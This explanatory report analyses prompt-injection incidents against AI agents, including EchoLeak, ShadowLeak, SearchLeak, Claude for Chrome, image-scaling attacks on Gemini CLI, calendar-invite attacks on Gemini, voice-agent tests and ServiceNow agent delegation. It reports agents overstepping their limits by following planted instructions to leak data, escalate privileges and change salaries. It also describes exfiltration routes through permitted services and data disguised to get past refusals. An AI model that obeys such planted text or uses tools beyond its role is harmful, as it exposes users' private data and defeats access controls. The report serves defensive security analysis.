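Aim's statements differ on whether a company could have protected itself. Ravia writes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, but the FAQ for Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says companies can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict how Copilot uses outside messages, which may explain the difference. Either way, Copilot combined outside email with internal files by default. If a company excludes outside email, Copilot can no longer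 summarise a client's message.

### How far EchoLeak was a composition failure

EchoLeak only partly meets the test for a composition failure. The link filter did not meet its specification, which was to remove outside links, and a tester could have found the gap by trying every form of link that the chat window accepts. The classifier also missed the kind of email it was built to catch, although nobody knows how to build a classifier that catches every such email.

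The browser contacted only sites on the permitted list, and the Teams service fetched addresses on request, as designed. Testing the list or the service separately would have found nothing wrong. The leak happened because a list meant to restrict addresses included a service that fetches any address.

Copilot needed filters because it put strangers' text and private files into the same prompt. That combination gave an attacker both data to steal and a way to request it, and the filter bugs determined the attack's route. In a chat program with no access to private data, the same gap in a link filter would have been a nuisance. The best argument for treating EchoLeak as a set of filter bugs is that repairing the link filter alone would have stopped this attack, but Aim reported several attack chains to Microsoft. If the combination is the underlying problem, fixing the bugs should lead to new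 attacks of the same kind through other gaps, and two later cases fit that prediction.

### ShadowLeak: data that left from OpenAI's servers

A week after EchoLeak became public, the security company Radware told OpenAI about a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which spends five to 30 minutes reading websites and documents before writing a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration in which a user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The inbox held a genuine message with the employee's name and address, and a planted one from the attacker. Deep Research read both and sent the personal details to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained them.

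In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the request that carried the data. In ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's browsing tool made it from OpenAI's own servers, so nothing had to appear on the user's screen and the traffic never crossed the company's network. Software that monitors employees' computers or filters the company's web traffic could not have detected it. Radware also found no equivalent of the browser's list of permitted sites to limit which addresses the agent could open.

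For a company's security staff, the practical difference may be smaller than Radware suggests. EchoLeak's request left from the employee's browser, so the company's monitoring could have caught it, which was not possible in the other case. But the request went to a Microsoft address, and few companies that use Teams would block or investigate that.

ChatGPT refused Radware's blunter requests, treated the attacker's address as suspicious, and would not put readable personal data into an address. Restrictions on the browsing tool also stopped some later attempts. Radware eventually got the model to disguise the data before passing it to the tool, and the request went through. This is content laundering within a single product. A check on outgoing requests can catch personal data only if the data is still recognisable when it reaches the check.

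Radware reports that the final version of its attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes from an email that Radware published and reports a 50% success rate for the same user request. Radware says it had several working variants, so the two companies may have tested different ones. A 50% success rate would still be useful to an attacker who can send a second email.

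### SearchLeak: a similar route through Copilot a year later

On 15 June 2026, a year after EchoLeak's disclosure, *SearchLeak*, by the security company Varonis, described a new way to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis found it in Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through an employee's mail, meetings and files. The company says the attack needed three weaknesses, and that removing any one of them would have stopped it.

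The attacker put the instructions in a link rather than in an email that Copilot retrieved. A link to the search page can include a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox on the attacker's behalf. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. OpenAI's builder for workspace agents had the same weakness that summer.

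Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any active content in Copilot's answer into plain text. But it ran after the model had finished writing, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser requested the attacker's picture before the safeguard ran. Each part worked correctly, and the leak came from the order in which they ran. This is a clearer composition failure than the gap in EchoLeak's link filter, because the safeguard would have passed a test on finished answers.

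The last step repeats EchoLeak almost exactly. The browser's list of permitted sites included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. One Bing service would fetch a picture from any address it received, so the data could pass through Bing to the attacker. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams in 2025, but Bing, another permitted service, gave attackers the same ability.

The setting that keeps outside mail away from Copilot would have blocked Aim's email but not Varonis' SearchLeak link, because an attacker can use any channel that brings a stranger's text to the model. SearchLeak did require a click, however, while EchoLeak did not.

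### Claude for Chrome and other browser extensions

An assistant can also follow instructions from another program on the same computer. Claude for Chrome is an extension, a small program added to the browser, that lets Anthropic's model read pages and act in a user's accounts. In May 2026 the browser security company LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let any other extension give Claude hidden instructions, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic responded by limiting outside requests to a set of approved tasks, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026).

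Another company, Manifold Security, found that this repair left a gap. The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had clicked. A malicious extension in the same browser could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. TechRadar gives the severity as 7.7 under the default settings and 9.6 if the user has let Claude act without asking first.

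The attacker's words never reach the model here, because the tasks are Anthropic's own. Limiting the instructions to approved ones was a sensible response to ClaudeBleed, but an approved task such as reading the inbox does harm when the wrong party starts it. Still, this is closer to an ordinary bug than EchoLeak is. Chrome marks clicks generated by a program, so Anthropic could have checked for the mark, and testing the extension alone would have shown that the check was missing. The attack also requires the user to have installed a malicious extension, which is much harder to arrange than sending an email.

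Manifold reported its findings on 21 May 2026. On 7 July, after eight more releases, it confirmed that the attack still worked. According to Techlicious, Anthropic had closed the reports, saying that an internal report already covered the faked clicks and that nothing outside its own systems could reach a second flaw, which was in a privileged mode. Independent researchers dispute the claim about the second flaw.

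### What the repairs changed

Microsoft's fixes to Copilot mainly closed the routes that researchers had shown it. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip embedded images and the previously overlooked types of link from incoming outside content. They also recommend separating outside text from trusted text in the prompt and basing access on where a request came from. SearchLeak showed that in 2026 Copilot could still follow instructions in an outsider's text, search private data and send the result out through an image. Microsoft has patched that chain too. Varonis does not describe the patch, but advises companies to check output as it is displayed and to look for permitted sites that fetch other URLs.

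Another leak followed within weeks. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, Varonis found a flaw that let a link make Copilot run instructions and send out data from connected services. Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025 and acknowledged it a month later. After the fix, ChatGPT could open web addresses only in the exact form it had received them, so it could no longer add private data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this restriction without having ChatGPT change an address. Radware reported the problem in September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

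ZombieAgent also shows how OpenAI tried to separate ChatGPT's connectors from its memory, the store of facts it keeps about a user between chats. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use its memory. But it could still read its memory first and then use a connector, so instructions that an attacker had planted in memory could direct it to the user's mail.

OpenAI described a stronger rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026). ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. An address the model has just built from someone's private data will not be in the index, so ChatGPT must look elsewhere or ask the user. OpenAI judged a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site can forward a request to an untrusted one. EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited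 much the same weakness in Microsoft's list.

The rule protects only the products that apply it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the rule, and that small leaks could still occur even with extra limits. OpenAI does not expect to keep planted instructions out. It wrote in March 2026 that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, and that designers should limit the damage a misled agent can do.

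ChatGPT can still read a user's mail and browse the web in the same task. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering personal accounts a Lockdown Mode, which users can turn on to restrict the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. With the mode on, the model continues to handle private data and outside text together. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison (2026), planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

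## Instructions hidden in images and speech

Pictures can be used to leak a company's private data, as in EchoLeak, and both pictures and sound can also contain instructions from an outsider. These instructions are harder to catch than those in an email because a chain often converts a file before the language model receives it. A check on the original file may therefore examine something quite different from what the model gets.

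### What happens to a file before the model receives it

Business automations commonly convert images and speech in four ways. Resizing shrinks large pictures to reduce computing costs. Text recognition turns the letters in a scanned invoice into searchable text. Captioning uses a model to describe a picture in words, and speech transcription turns a caller's voice into text. Each conversion loses information. For example, a caption omits most of what is in the picture, and a transcript omits the sound of the voice, which may have been the only sign that the caller was an impostor.

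Suppose the support desk described earlier starts to accept photos. When a customer attaches a picture of a broken kettle, a captioning model describes it and model A adds the description to its summary. If a stranger sends a picture with instructions written in it, those instructions may end up in the caption. The company's virus scanner would find a valid image file and its text filter would find a harmless email, but neither would check the caption. Model B would then receive the stranger's words as a caption from the company's own software, which is another case of content laundering.

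The company could run its text filter on the caption instead, which can work wherever a conversion produces text. But many models now accept pictures and sound directly, so the filter has no text to check. The company would also have to run text recognition on the picture, using the exact copy that the model receives, because resizing can change what a picture shows.

### A picture that changes when it shrinks

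In 2019 Xiao and colleagues showed that someone can make a picture that looks like one thing at full size and another when shrunk. Bentham's Gaze's *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (2021) reproduces their example, in which a group of sheep becomes a wolf. This is possible because software calculates each pixel of the smaller copy from a sample of the original pixels.

The early attacks mostly targeted image-recognition systems that required pictures of a fixed size. An attack might make such a system label a sheep as a wolf, but an assistant with connectors can do much more damage. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, a Google tool for using the Gemini model by typing commands. The researchers linked the tool to Zapier, a no-code automation service that connects to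 many business applications.

In the demonstration, a user gives Gemini CLI an ordinary-looking picture. Instructions invisible at full size become readable when the picture is scaled down. Gemini follows them and uses Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The tool doesn't show the user the smaller picture, and nobody approves the email.

Trail of Bits reports that image-scaling attacks also worked on these products:

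- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers, with a Gemini model
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

The Trail of Bits post describes a data leak in detail only for Gemini CLI and gives no success rates. The company says that the problem extends far beyond the products it lists. That is plausible because shrinking images is routine, but nearly all the published evidence concerns Google's products. An attacker also has to prepare the picture to match the way each product shrinks images.

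Vertex AI Studio made the mismatch worse by displaying the full-size picture while the model received the small one. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that a victim who never sees the rescaled image is less likely to discover the attack. Even an employee who carefully inspected the file before uploading it would not have seen the version the model received.

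### The setting that let the email go out

Gemini CLI can prompt the user for approval before it carries out a connector's action. It did not do so here because the researchers used the default configuration for Zapier's connector, which marks the connector as trusted. Gemini CLI automatically approves all actions from a trusted connector.

*Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, AllMind AI's news summary for investors, reports that Google did not consider this a security vulnerability in its product's default configuration, because the attack works only if users override the default safety settings. This second-hand account is compatible with what Trail of Bits found. Google's product may well ask for users' approval by default, but setting up the Zapier connector in the standard way would switch that protection off, perhaps without the user realising it. The Trail of Bits post mentions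 no reply or fix from Google, Zapier or Genspark.

In April 2026, after a different flaw, Google began tightening a related setting in Gemini CLI, a mode that approves every action (The Hacker News, 2026). That mode had ignored the user's list of permitted tools, so text from an outsider, such as a GitHub issue, could lead Gemini CLI to run commands. Such a list is useful in automations that run with nobody present to approve actions. However, it would have stopped the calendar leak only if it had left out either the calendar or outgoing email, and an office assistant may well need both.

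The calendar leak largely fits the test for a composition failure. The resizing software produced a proper smaller copy, and testing it on ordinary photos would have found nothing wrong. Zapier sent the email as instructed. Gemini read the words in the picture correctly but treated them as a request from the user, the same weakness that planted emails exploit. The automatic approval is closer to an ordinary configuration mistake, since anyone who reviewed the connector's settings could have spotted it.

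Trail of Bits advises developers to stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. It advises against simply looking for a safer way to shrink them, because the attack is not limited to the common methods. If developers must convert an image, the company says they should show the user a preview of what the model will receive, even in a command-line tool. A preview would not help the automated support desk, where nobody would look at it. The company's main recommendation is that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. This suits the support desk better because it applies to any kind of input.

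Fixing image resizing alone would also leave other conversions open to attack. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a later talk on the research at Black Hat Europe (2025), lists audio transformations among the other processing steps that can allow prompt injection.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

An outsider's words can also end up as speech or a physical action. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant with instructions planted in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The instructions were plain text, not hidden in an image or a sound. They were usually in a meeting title, and they reached the assistant when the user asked about upcoming events.

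In one demonstration, Google Assistant read abuse aloud to the user while presenting the week's events. In others, Gemini turned on a boiler, switched on the lights or opened the windows in a flat with internet-connected devices. It also started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, and sent meeting titles to a server the researchers controlled. The researchers used only their own accounts and devices. The paper lists 14 scenarios, but one comes from an earlier blog post, and phishing and a self-spreading worm are presented as extensions of other attacks.

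Google had taken precautions against one part of the assistant misusing another. The assistant consists of a main model, called the orchestrator, and separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working material stayed private. But the orchestrator received every agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included the title of the invitation. After the user sent another message, the orchestrator started the home agent, as the rules allowed. The calendar agent reported the title accurately, and the home agent opened the windows as instructed. The precautions failed because they did not limit whose text could influence the orchestrator's instructions to the other agents.

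### How serious the researchers judged the threats to be

Nassi and colleagues rated each threat with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the victim has to do. According to the paper, most of the attacks average 2.5, above the 2.4 needed for "very likely", because they require only a laptop, some computing skill, the victim's email address and a common request from the victim.

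| Threat | Risk in early 2025 | Risk with the researchers' proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
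| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper rates ten of the 14 threats as high or worse, which is 71%, not the 73% it states. "Very likely" describes how easy an attack is to carry out, not how often it succeeds, and the paper reports no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, notes that asking about the calendar does not guarantee that the planted instructions take effect.

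The scores also don't account for a setting that lets users keep strangers' invitations off their calendars. Nassi and colleagues reply that most people probably keep the default setting, and that some attackers, such as a boss or a former friend, would not be strangers. The argument about attackers the victim knows is strong for threats to a person's home or location but weaker for mass attacks on companies.

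The lower ratings in the last column depend on a narrow margin. With the proposed defences, the six likelihood scores average 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for rating an attack "moderately likely". One extra point on any of the six scores, for instance if an attacker needed weeks of preparation rather than months, would return the six medium risks to high.

### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In a statement printed in the paper, Google describes three main changes. The assistant now asks for confirmation before many sensitive operations, including those that control devices or cross from one application to another. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out planted instructions. The company says it tested the defences on the original attacks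 and many variations, and deployed them to all users before the research became public.

The researchers had carried out most of the scenarios on Google's live products, although the statement calls them theoretical. The confirmation step should be the most durable of the three changes, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Somebody who has just asked about meetings would probably refuse a request to open the windows, but a request to open a meeting link would seem much more natural, so confirmation would offer less protection there.

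The changes did not block every route of attack. *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp* (Caswell, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a security company had found another prompt injection flaw in Gemini on Android phones, this time exploited through WhatsApp messages.

### Automated phone agents

Companies also use voice agents to answer calls and act on customer records. Phone fraud works against human staff too. In 2026 a hacker stole personal information about more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido, using only a phone call to a customer support worker and a fake web page that captured the worker's login (Whittaker, 2026, *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's*). A company that replaces its call centre with software may therefore be replacing a system that was already unsafe, but it has little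 published evidence on whether the software is safer.

Most published tests examine an audio model by itself. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) compares four earlier test suites: VoiceBench, AudioTrust, AudioJailbreak and Jailbreak-AudioBench. None covers a complete agent, a multi-turn conversation or access to a database. Some measure whether changes in speed, tone or background noise make a model more likely to give a harmful answer, but these tests cannot show whether a caller could get an agent to reveal another customer's bank balance.

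Few tests cover whole phone agents, and Aegis describes itself as the first systematic framework for testing them. The researchers used seven audio models to build simulated agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company. Each agent had to verify the caller and could then carry out tasks such as transferring money or resetting a password. A language model played the attacker through a synthetic voice, with up to ten turns per call. The researchers ran the tests both with agents that could read customer records directly and with agents that could only send queries through an intermediate layer and interpret the results.

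| What the caller tried to do | Success rate with direct access | Success rate with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Obtain private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gain powers the caller should not have (privilege escalation) | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Waste the agent's time or resources | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

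The ranges run from the most resistant model to the least. Changing only the connection to the database eliminated the first two kinds of attack for every model. Testing the models alone could not have revealed this. The same change did little to prevent misuse of the agent's legitimate powers. After the change, planting false instructions succeeded slightly more often against all five commercial models from OpenAI and Google.

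The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Li and colleagues describe 50 attempts per model for each kind of attack, which could produce only even percentages, so published rates such as 10.4% must come from averaging or a different count. A language model judged success from transcripts of the calls, so a transcription error could affect the result. The bank agent also had instructions never to refuse help or send customers elsewhere, which may have made it easier to exploit. However, human callers got past the identity checks more often than synthetic ones did, so the rates for that attack may be too low. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

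Aegis also leaves out speech-to-text conversion, the conversion that matters most in many phone systems. Its agents use audio models that take in speech directly, while other systems use a separate model to transcribe the call and pass the text to a language model. *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an attack on transcription. Researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in speech-recognition models such as Whisper and Parakeet, using the victim's own voice as the trigger. In the headline example, the victim says hello and the AI agent receives a request to transfer $5,000. Two minutes of recorded speech were enough to plant the backdoor.

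The transcription model is itself corrupt, so this is not a pure composition failure. But a company that tested the model's accuracy on other people's voices could easily miss the problem. The next model in the chain receives only the text, which does not show that the caller said something else. A text filter would not help much either, because a request to transfer money is normal for a bank. Only the caller knows what they said, so the agent should read the payment back and wait for approval. The caller should approve it by pressing a key on the phone or confirming in the bank's app, because the same transcription model could turn a spoken "no" into a "yes".

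## ServiceNow agents that recruited more powerful agents

In the attack on Google's assistant, text from a calendar invitation passed through an orchestrator and triggered a different agent. Agents in business software can also pass work to each other, and a colleague with a limited account may plant the text. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for IT support, personnel requests and other internal services. ServiceNow has 8,400 customer organisations, including 85% of the Fortune 500, according to a press release from AppOmni (2025).

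The demonstration used Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features. It includes ready-made agents, and customers can build their own by describing them in plain English. One agent might summarise a ticket (the record of a request or fault) while another updates it.

### How the agents find each other

In most of the automations described so far, the designer decided which parts to connect. ServiceNow's agents can also find each other while they work, through a feature called agent discovery. If an agent cannot complete a request alone, the platform can bring in another, even if nobody has put the two in the same workflow.

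AppOmni found that agents can discover each other only if three settings allow it, and that all three did by default. First, the agents must use a language model that supports discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one hosted by Microsoft, and both supported it. Second, the agents must belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically groups agents into a team when a customer makes them available in the same chat assistant, often without the customer realising. Third, each agent must be marked as discoverable, which happens when someone publishes it.

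The third setting is easy to misunderstand. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* says a discoverable agent starts when it matches what a user types. An administrator who read only that description would not learn that other agents might recruit it too.

Two background components then pass on the work. The AiA ReAct Engine manages the flow of information between agents and assigns them tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches the team's discoverable agents for the most suitable one. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators do not know that these two components exist.

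### The ticket test

Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's research, put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised IT tickets and could read and summarise them. The other managed records and could read, create and update tickets and similar items. Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

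Acting as that user, Costello filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. The instructions were about another ticket, which the user did not have permission to open.

The administrator then gave the categorising agent a routine task that involved reading the new ticket. The agent followed the instructions in the ticket's description. These instructions required changing a record, which was outside the agent's job, so the platform brought in the record-managing agent. The text of the restricted ticket ended up in the new ticket, which the low-privileged user could read because they owned it.

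This is second-order prompt injection, in which the agent that reads the planted text gets another agent to act on it. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* uses the term more loosely, for attacks that work through data an agent processes instead of a user's direct input, which describes any indirect prompt injection. In the ServiceNow case, the second agent greatly increased the possible damage. AppOmni describes the categorising agent as able only to read and summarise, so someone reviewing it alone would have found little to worry about.

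In other tests, AppOmni used more complex instructions to make agents give a malicious user the administrator role or email the contents of records to an outside address. The ticket test and the role change are both privilege escalation, but the role change is much more serious because it gives the attacker control of the system rather than just the contents of one ticket.

### Whose permissions applied

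ServiceNow's access control lists define which roles a user needs to perform an action. The list protecting the restricted ticket worked as long as the low-privileged user tried to open the ticket directly.

Agents also have access control lists, but ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* warns that these lists only determine who can start an agent, not what it can reach while running. Its reach depends on the identity it runs under, which by default is that of the person who started it. When one component starts another, the platform checks whether the first component's identity is allowed to start the second. The administrator's identity could therefore carry over from one agent to the next.

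| Step | Whose permissions applied | Why the platform allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing the new ticket | The low-privileged user's | This user may file tickets |
| Starting the categorising agent | The administrator's | The administrator may use it |
| Bringing in the record-managing agent | The administrator's | The administrator may use it too |
| Reading the restricted ticket | The administrator's | Administrators may read it |
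| Copying its text into the new ticket | The administrator's | Administrators may edit tickets |
| Reading the copy | The low-privileged user's | Users may read their own tickets |

Every step was allowed, but together the steps gave the user a text that the access rules were supposed to withhold. None of the checks in the middle four rows depended on who had written the instructions the agents were following.

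### The confused deputy

The administrator's agents acted as a confused deputy, using their legitimate powers for someone who lacked them. This can also happen in ordinary software. Suppose a reporting program can write to any folder on a company's server and saves each report wherever the user chooses. An employee without access to the payroll folder could choose a payroll file as the destination, and the program would overwrite it. The program would have permission to do this, but it should have checked whether the employee did too.

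A common way to prevent this is to run the program with the permissions of whoever made the request. ServiceNow's default follows the same idea and stops direct attempts. If the low-privileged user had started the record-managing agent and asked for the restricted ticket, the agent would have run as that user, and the access control list would have blocked the request.

The default fails when one person starts the agent and another writes the instructions it follows. The platform treated the administrator as the source of everything the agents did, but the instruction to copy the restricted ticket came from the low-privileged user. The damage also depends on who starts the agent. If an ordinary support worker had started it, the ticket could have exposed only what that worker was allowed to see.

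Another approach is to limit an agent's permissions to what its task requires, as OpenAI recommends in its security guidance for companies. ServiceNow offers role masking for this purpose. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, an agent with a role mask can use only those of the user's roles that are also on the agent's approved list. The mask never adds roles, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*.

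A strict mask could have stopped an agent from making someone an administrator, but it might not have protected the restricted ticket, because the mask applies to roles rather than individual records. The record-managing agent needs a role that lets it edit tickets, and that role may well cover the restricted ticket too.

In its documentation, ServiceNow describes the belief that access control lists govern an agent's actions as "a common source of confusion". It also warns that using only one of the controls leaves a gap.

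### Why the injection filter did not stop it

AppOmni ran all its tests with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection turned on. This protection is part of Now Assist Guardian, which uses a language model trained on known attack techniques to check other models' inputs and outputs. ServiceNow warns that it may miss some attempts.

But the filter can be on without blocking anything. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, updated in July 2025, says that the filter detects and logs attacks, and that customers can also set it to block them. By default it only logs them. AppOmni does not say which setting it used, so the filter may have missed the planted text, or it may have logged the attack and let it continue. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well the filter recognises attacks, but it shows that a customer could have the protection on and still lose data.

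ServiceNow recommends reviewing the logs for a while before turning on blocking, to see how often the filter raises an alert. This is sensible, because tickets, like business emails, are full of legitimate requests. The request in the test was improper mainly because the person who made it had no right to see the other ticket, and a filter that examines only the wording can't detect that.

### Intended behaviour or risky defaults

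When AppOmni reported its findings, ServiceNow's security team replied that the behaviour was intended. It updated the documentation to explain the risks more clearly, but did not treat agent discovery as a flaw.

Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, but he found that alarming because the default settings produced the behaviour. The Hacker News quoted him as saying that companies that don't examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk".

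That goes further than AppOmni's evidence. The three defaults let agents find each other, but AppOmni writes that the attack works only when the agents' tools can run without a person's approval. ServiceNow has a setting that overrides approval requirements, but lists it as off by default. In AppOmni's later demonstration, the record-managing agent's tool for creating records required approval. Nobody has published figures on how many customers let powerful tools run without approval.

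AppOmni has the better argument about automatic teams. A company that adds two agents to the same chat assistant may only want employees to have both available, but by default one agent can also use the other's powers, even though the company never decided to allow it. Better documentation helps only administrators who know to look for the setting. Whoever is responsible for checking the defaults, it would be safer to keep agents apart until somebody chose to connect them.

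ServiceNow's reply also makes this one of the clearest composition failures so far. The access control lists, the delegation and the record-managing agent all worked as designed. The categorising agent departed from its task by following the ticket's instructions, and a more resistant model might have ignored them. But no available model resists every malicious instruction, and the platform gave a misled agent access to tools much more powerful than its own.

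A separate ServiceNow test supports the view that permissions are the main problem. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that during an internal test in 2025, the company's security team persuaded an agent that handled routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. The agent was not supposed to use the function that changed pay records, but nothing prevented it. The account is second-hand, from an interview that ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, gave another publication. The test involved a single agent, so it was not second-order prompt injection. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes the same weakness as a common problem, in which only the agent's own reasoning keeps it from using tools outside its intended job.

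After an update described by Chen, a ServiceNow employee, people building an agent must specify who can discover and use it before they can continue. This requirement would not have stopped the ticket test, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents. By default, agents also still ran as the person who started them.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in these findings. On the day it published them, it launched AgentGuard, which monitors ServiceNow's agents, and the research post promotes the product. The company designed the test itself and gives no success rate. Still, ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so there is little reason to doubt the basic finding. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry in a public database of agent products, lists AppOmni's work as risk research, not as an incident. The Index found no published third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

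### What the recommended settings would cost

AppOmni's main recommendation is to run powerful tools in supervised mode, so that a person must approve each action. In the ticket test, the administrator would have been asked to approve rewriting a ticket after requesting something much simpler, and an attentive administrator would probably have refused.

Supervision requires someone to be there and read each request carefully. An administrator who handles hundreds of tickets may start approving changes out of habit, especially if nearly all of them are legitimate. Supervision is also hard to use with agents that start automatically, such as when a ticket arrives, because no user is in the conversation to give approval. A company could supervise only the most dangerous actions, such as changing roles or sending email outside the company, but it might then leave agents free to copy text from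 one ticket to another because that looks harmless.

AppOmni also recommends splitting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for its task. The categorising agent could then have summarised the ticket but could not have brought in the record-managing agent. Unlike supervision, this doesn't depend on anyone noticing a suspicious request.

Separating agents into teams removes some of the convenience of discovery, because someone has to anticipate which tasks need agents from two teams and connect them. Some tasks also require a risky combination of abilities in one team, such as reading help desk tickets and then updating them, as in AppOmni's test. AppOmni acknowledges that separation limits the damage to what one team's agents can do but does not eliminate the risk.

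A company can go further and turn off agent discovery in ServiceNow's chat assistant. According to ServiceNow, the assistant still answers questions but no longer uses any agents. This is much safer, but the company loses most of what it installed the agents to do.

AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents by comparing the original task with the tools they used, since a request to categorise a ticket should not end with edits to unrelated records. This comparison is useful even without AppOmni's product, but an alert may arrive only after the attacker has read the data.

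ServiceNow's automatic kill switch is meant to detect runaway agents, and by default it only issues a warning. Under the default thresholds, at least 25 different records must show excessive activity, so one copied ticket would not trigger it. Such limits may be more useful against instructions that replicate, which can cause many similar actions in a short time.

Access to one agent can lead to others on platforms besides ServiceNow. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported in July that researchers had used a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. Separate teams or projects help only if the platform enforces the boundary between them.

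### The January flaw

In January 2026 AppOmni and ServiceNow disclosed another problem on the same platform, this one a conventional security bug. AppOmni had found that someone without an account could impersonate any ServiceNow user using that person's email address. The official record is MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), and CyberScoop gives the bug's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

Two mistakes made the impersonation possible. ServiceNow used the same built-in secret for outside AI agents' connections at every customer, so the secret offered little protection. The platform also needed only an email address to link an outsider to a user's account, without a second check such as a code from an authenticator app.

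AppOmni considered these mistakes a relatively minor risk on their own. An impostor could send a support worker a message in a colleague's name, but could not see the reply. The built-in record-managing agent made the mistakes far more dangerous. While posing as an administrator, Costello got the agent to create a new account and give it the administrator role, which let him log in with full control.

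This was the same built-in agent that AppOmni had used in the ticket test. The November post describes it as having access to tickets and similar records, while the January post says it could create records in any table, including the one that determines each user's roles.

Supervised mode on the agent's tool for creating records did not prevent the attack. The platform mistook the impostor for the administrator, so the impostor could give the approval it required. Supervised mode therefore depends on reliably identifying the person who approves an action. Separate teams would not have helped either, because the impostor could start the record-managing agent without going through another agent.

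The agent only had to be active, even if it was not available in a chat assistant, and the impersonated user had to have the necessary permissions. AppOmni therefore recommends that companies switch off agents they do not use. ServiceNow's management tool can flag those idle for more than 90 days.

The impersonation flaw does not meet the test for a composition failure, because someone testing the identity check alone could have found it, and repairing that check would have stopped the attack without any change to the agent. But the amount of damage depended on what was connected to the identity check. GCVE classifies the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits the agent's excessive powers better than the faulty identity check. Costello, quoted by Willing (2026) in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, says that agents greatly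 amplify the effects of traditional flaws.

AppOmni reported the problem to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts and supplied patches for customers who run their own, according to The Hacker News (2026). The company replaced the shared secret and removed the record-managing agent. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the repair.

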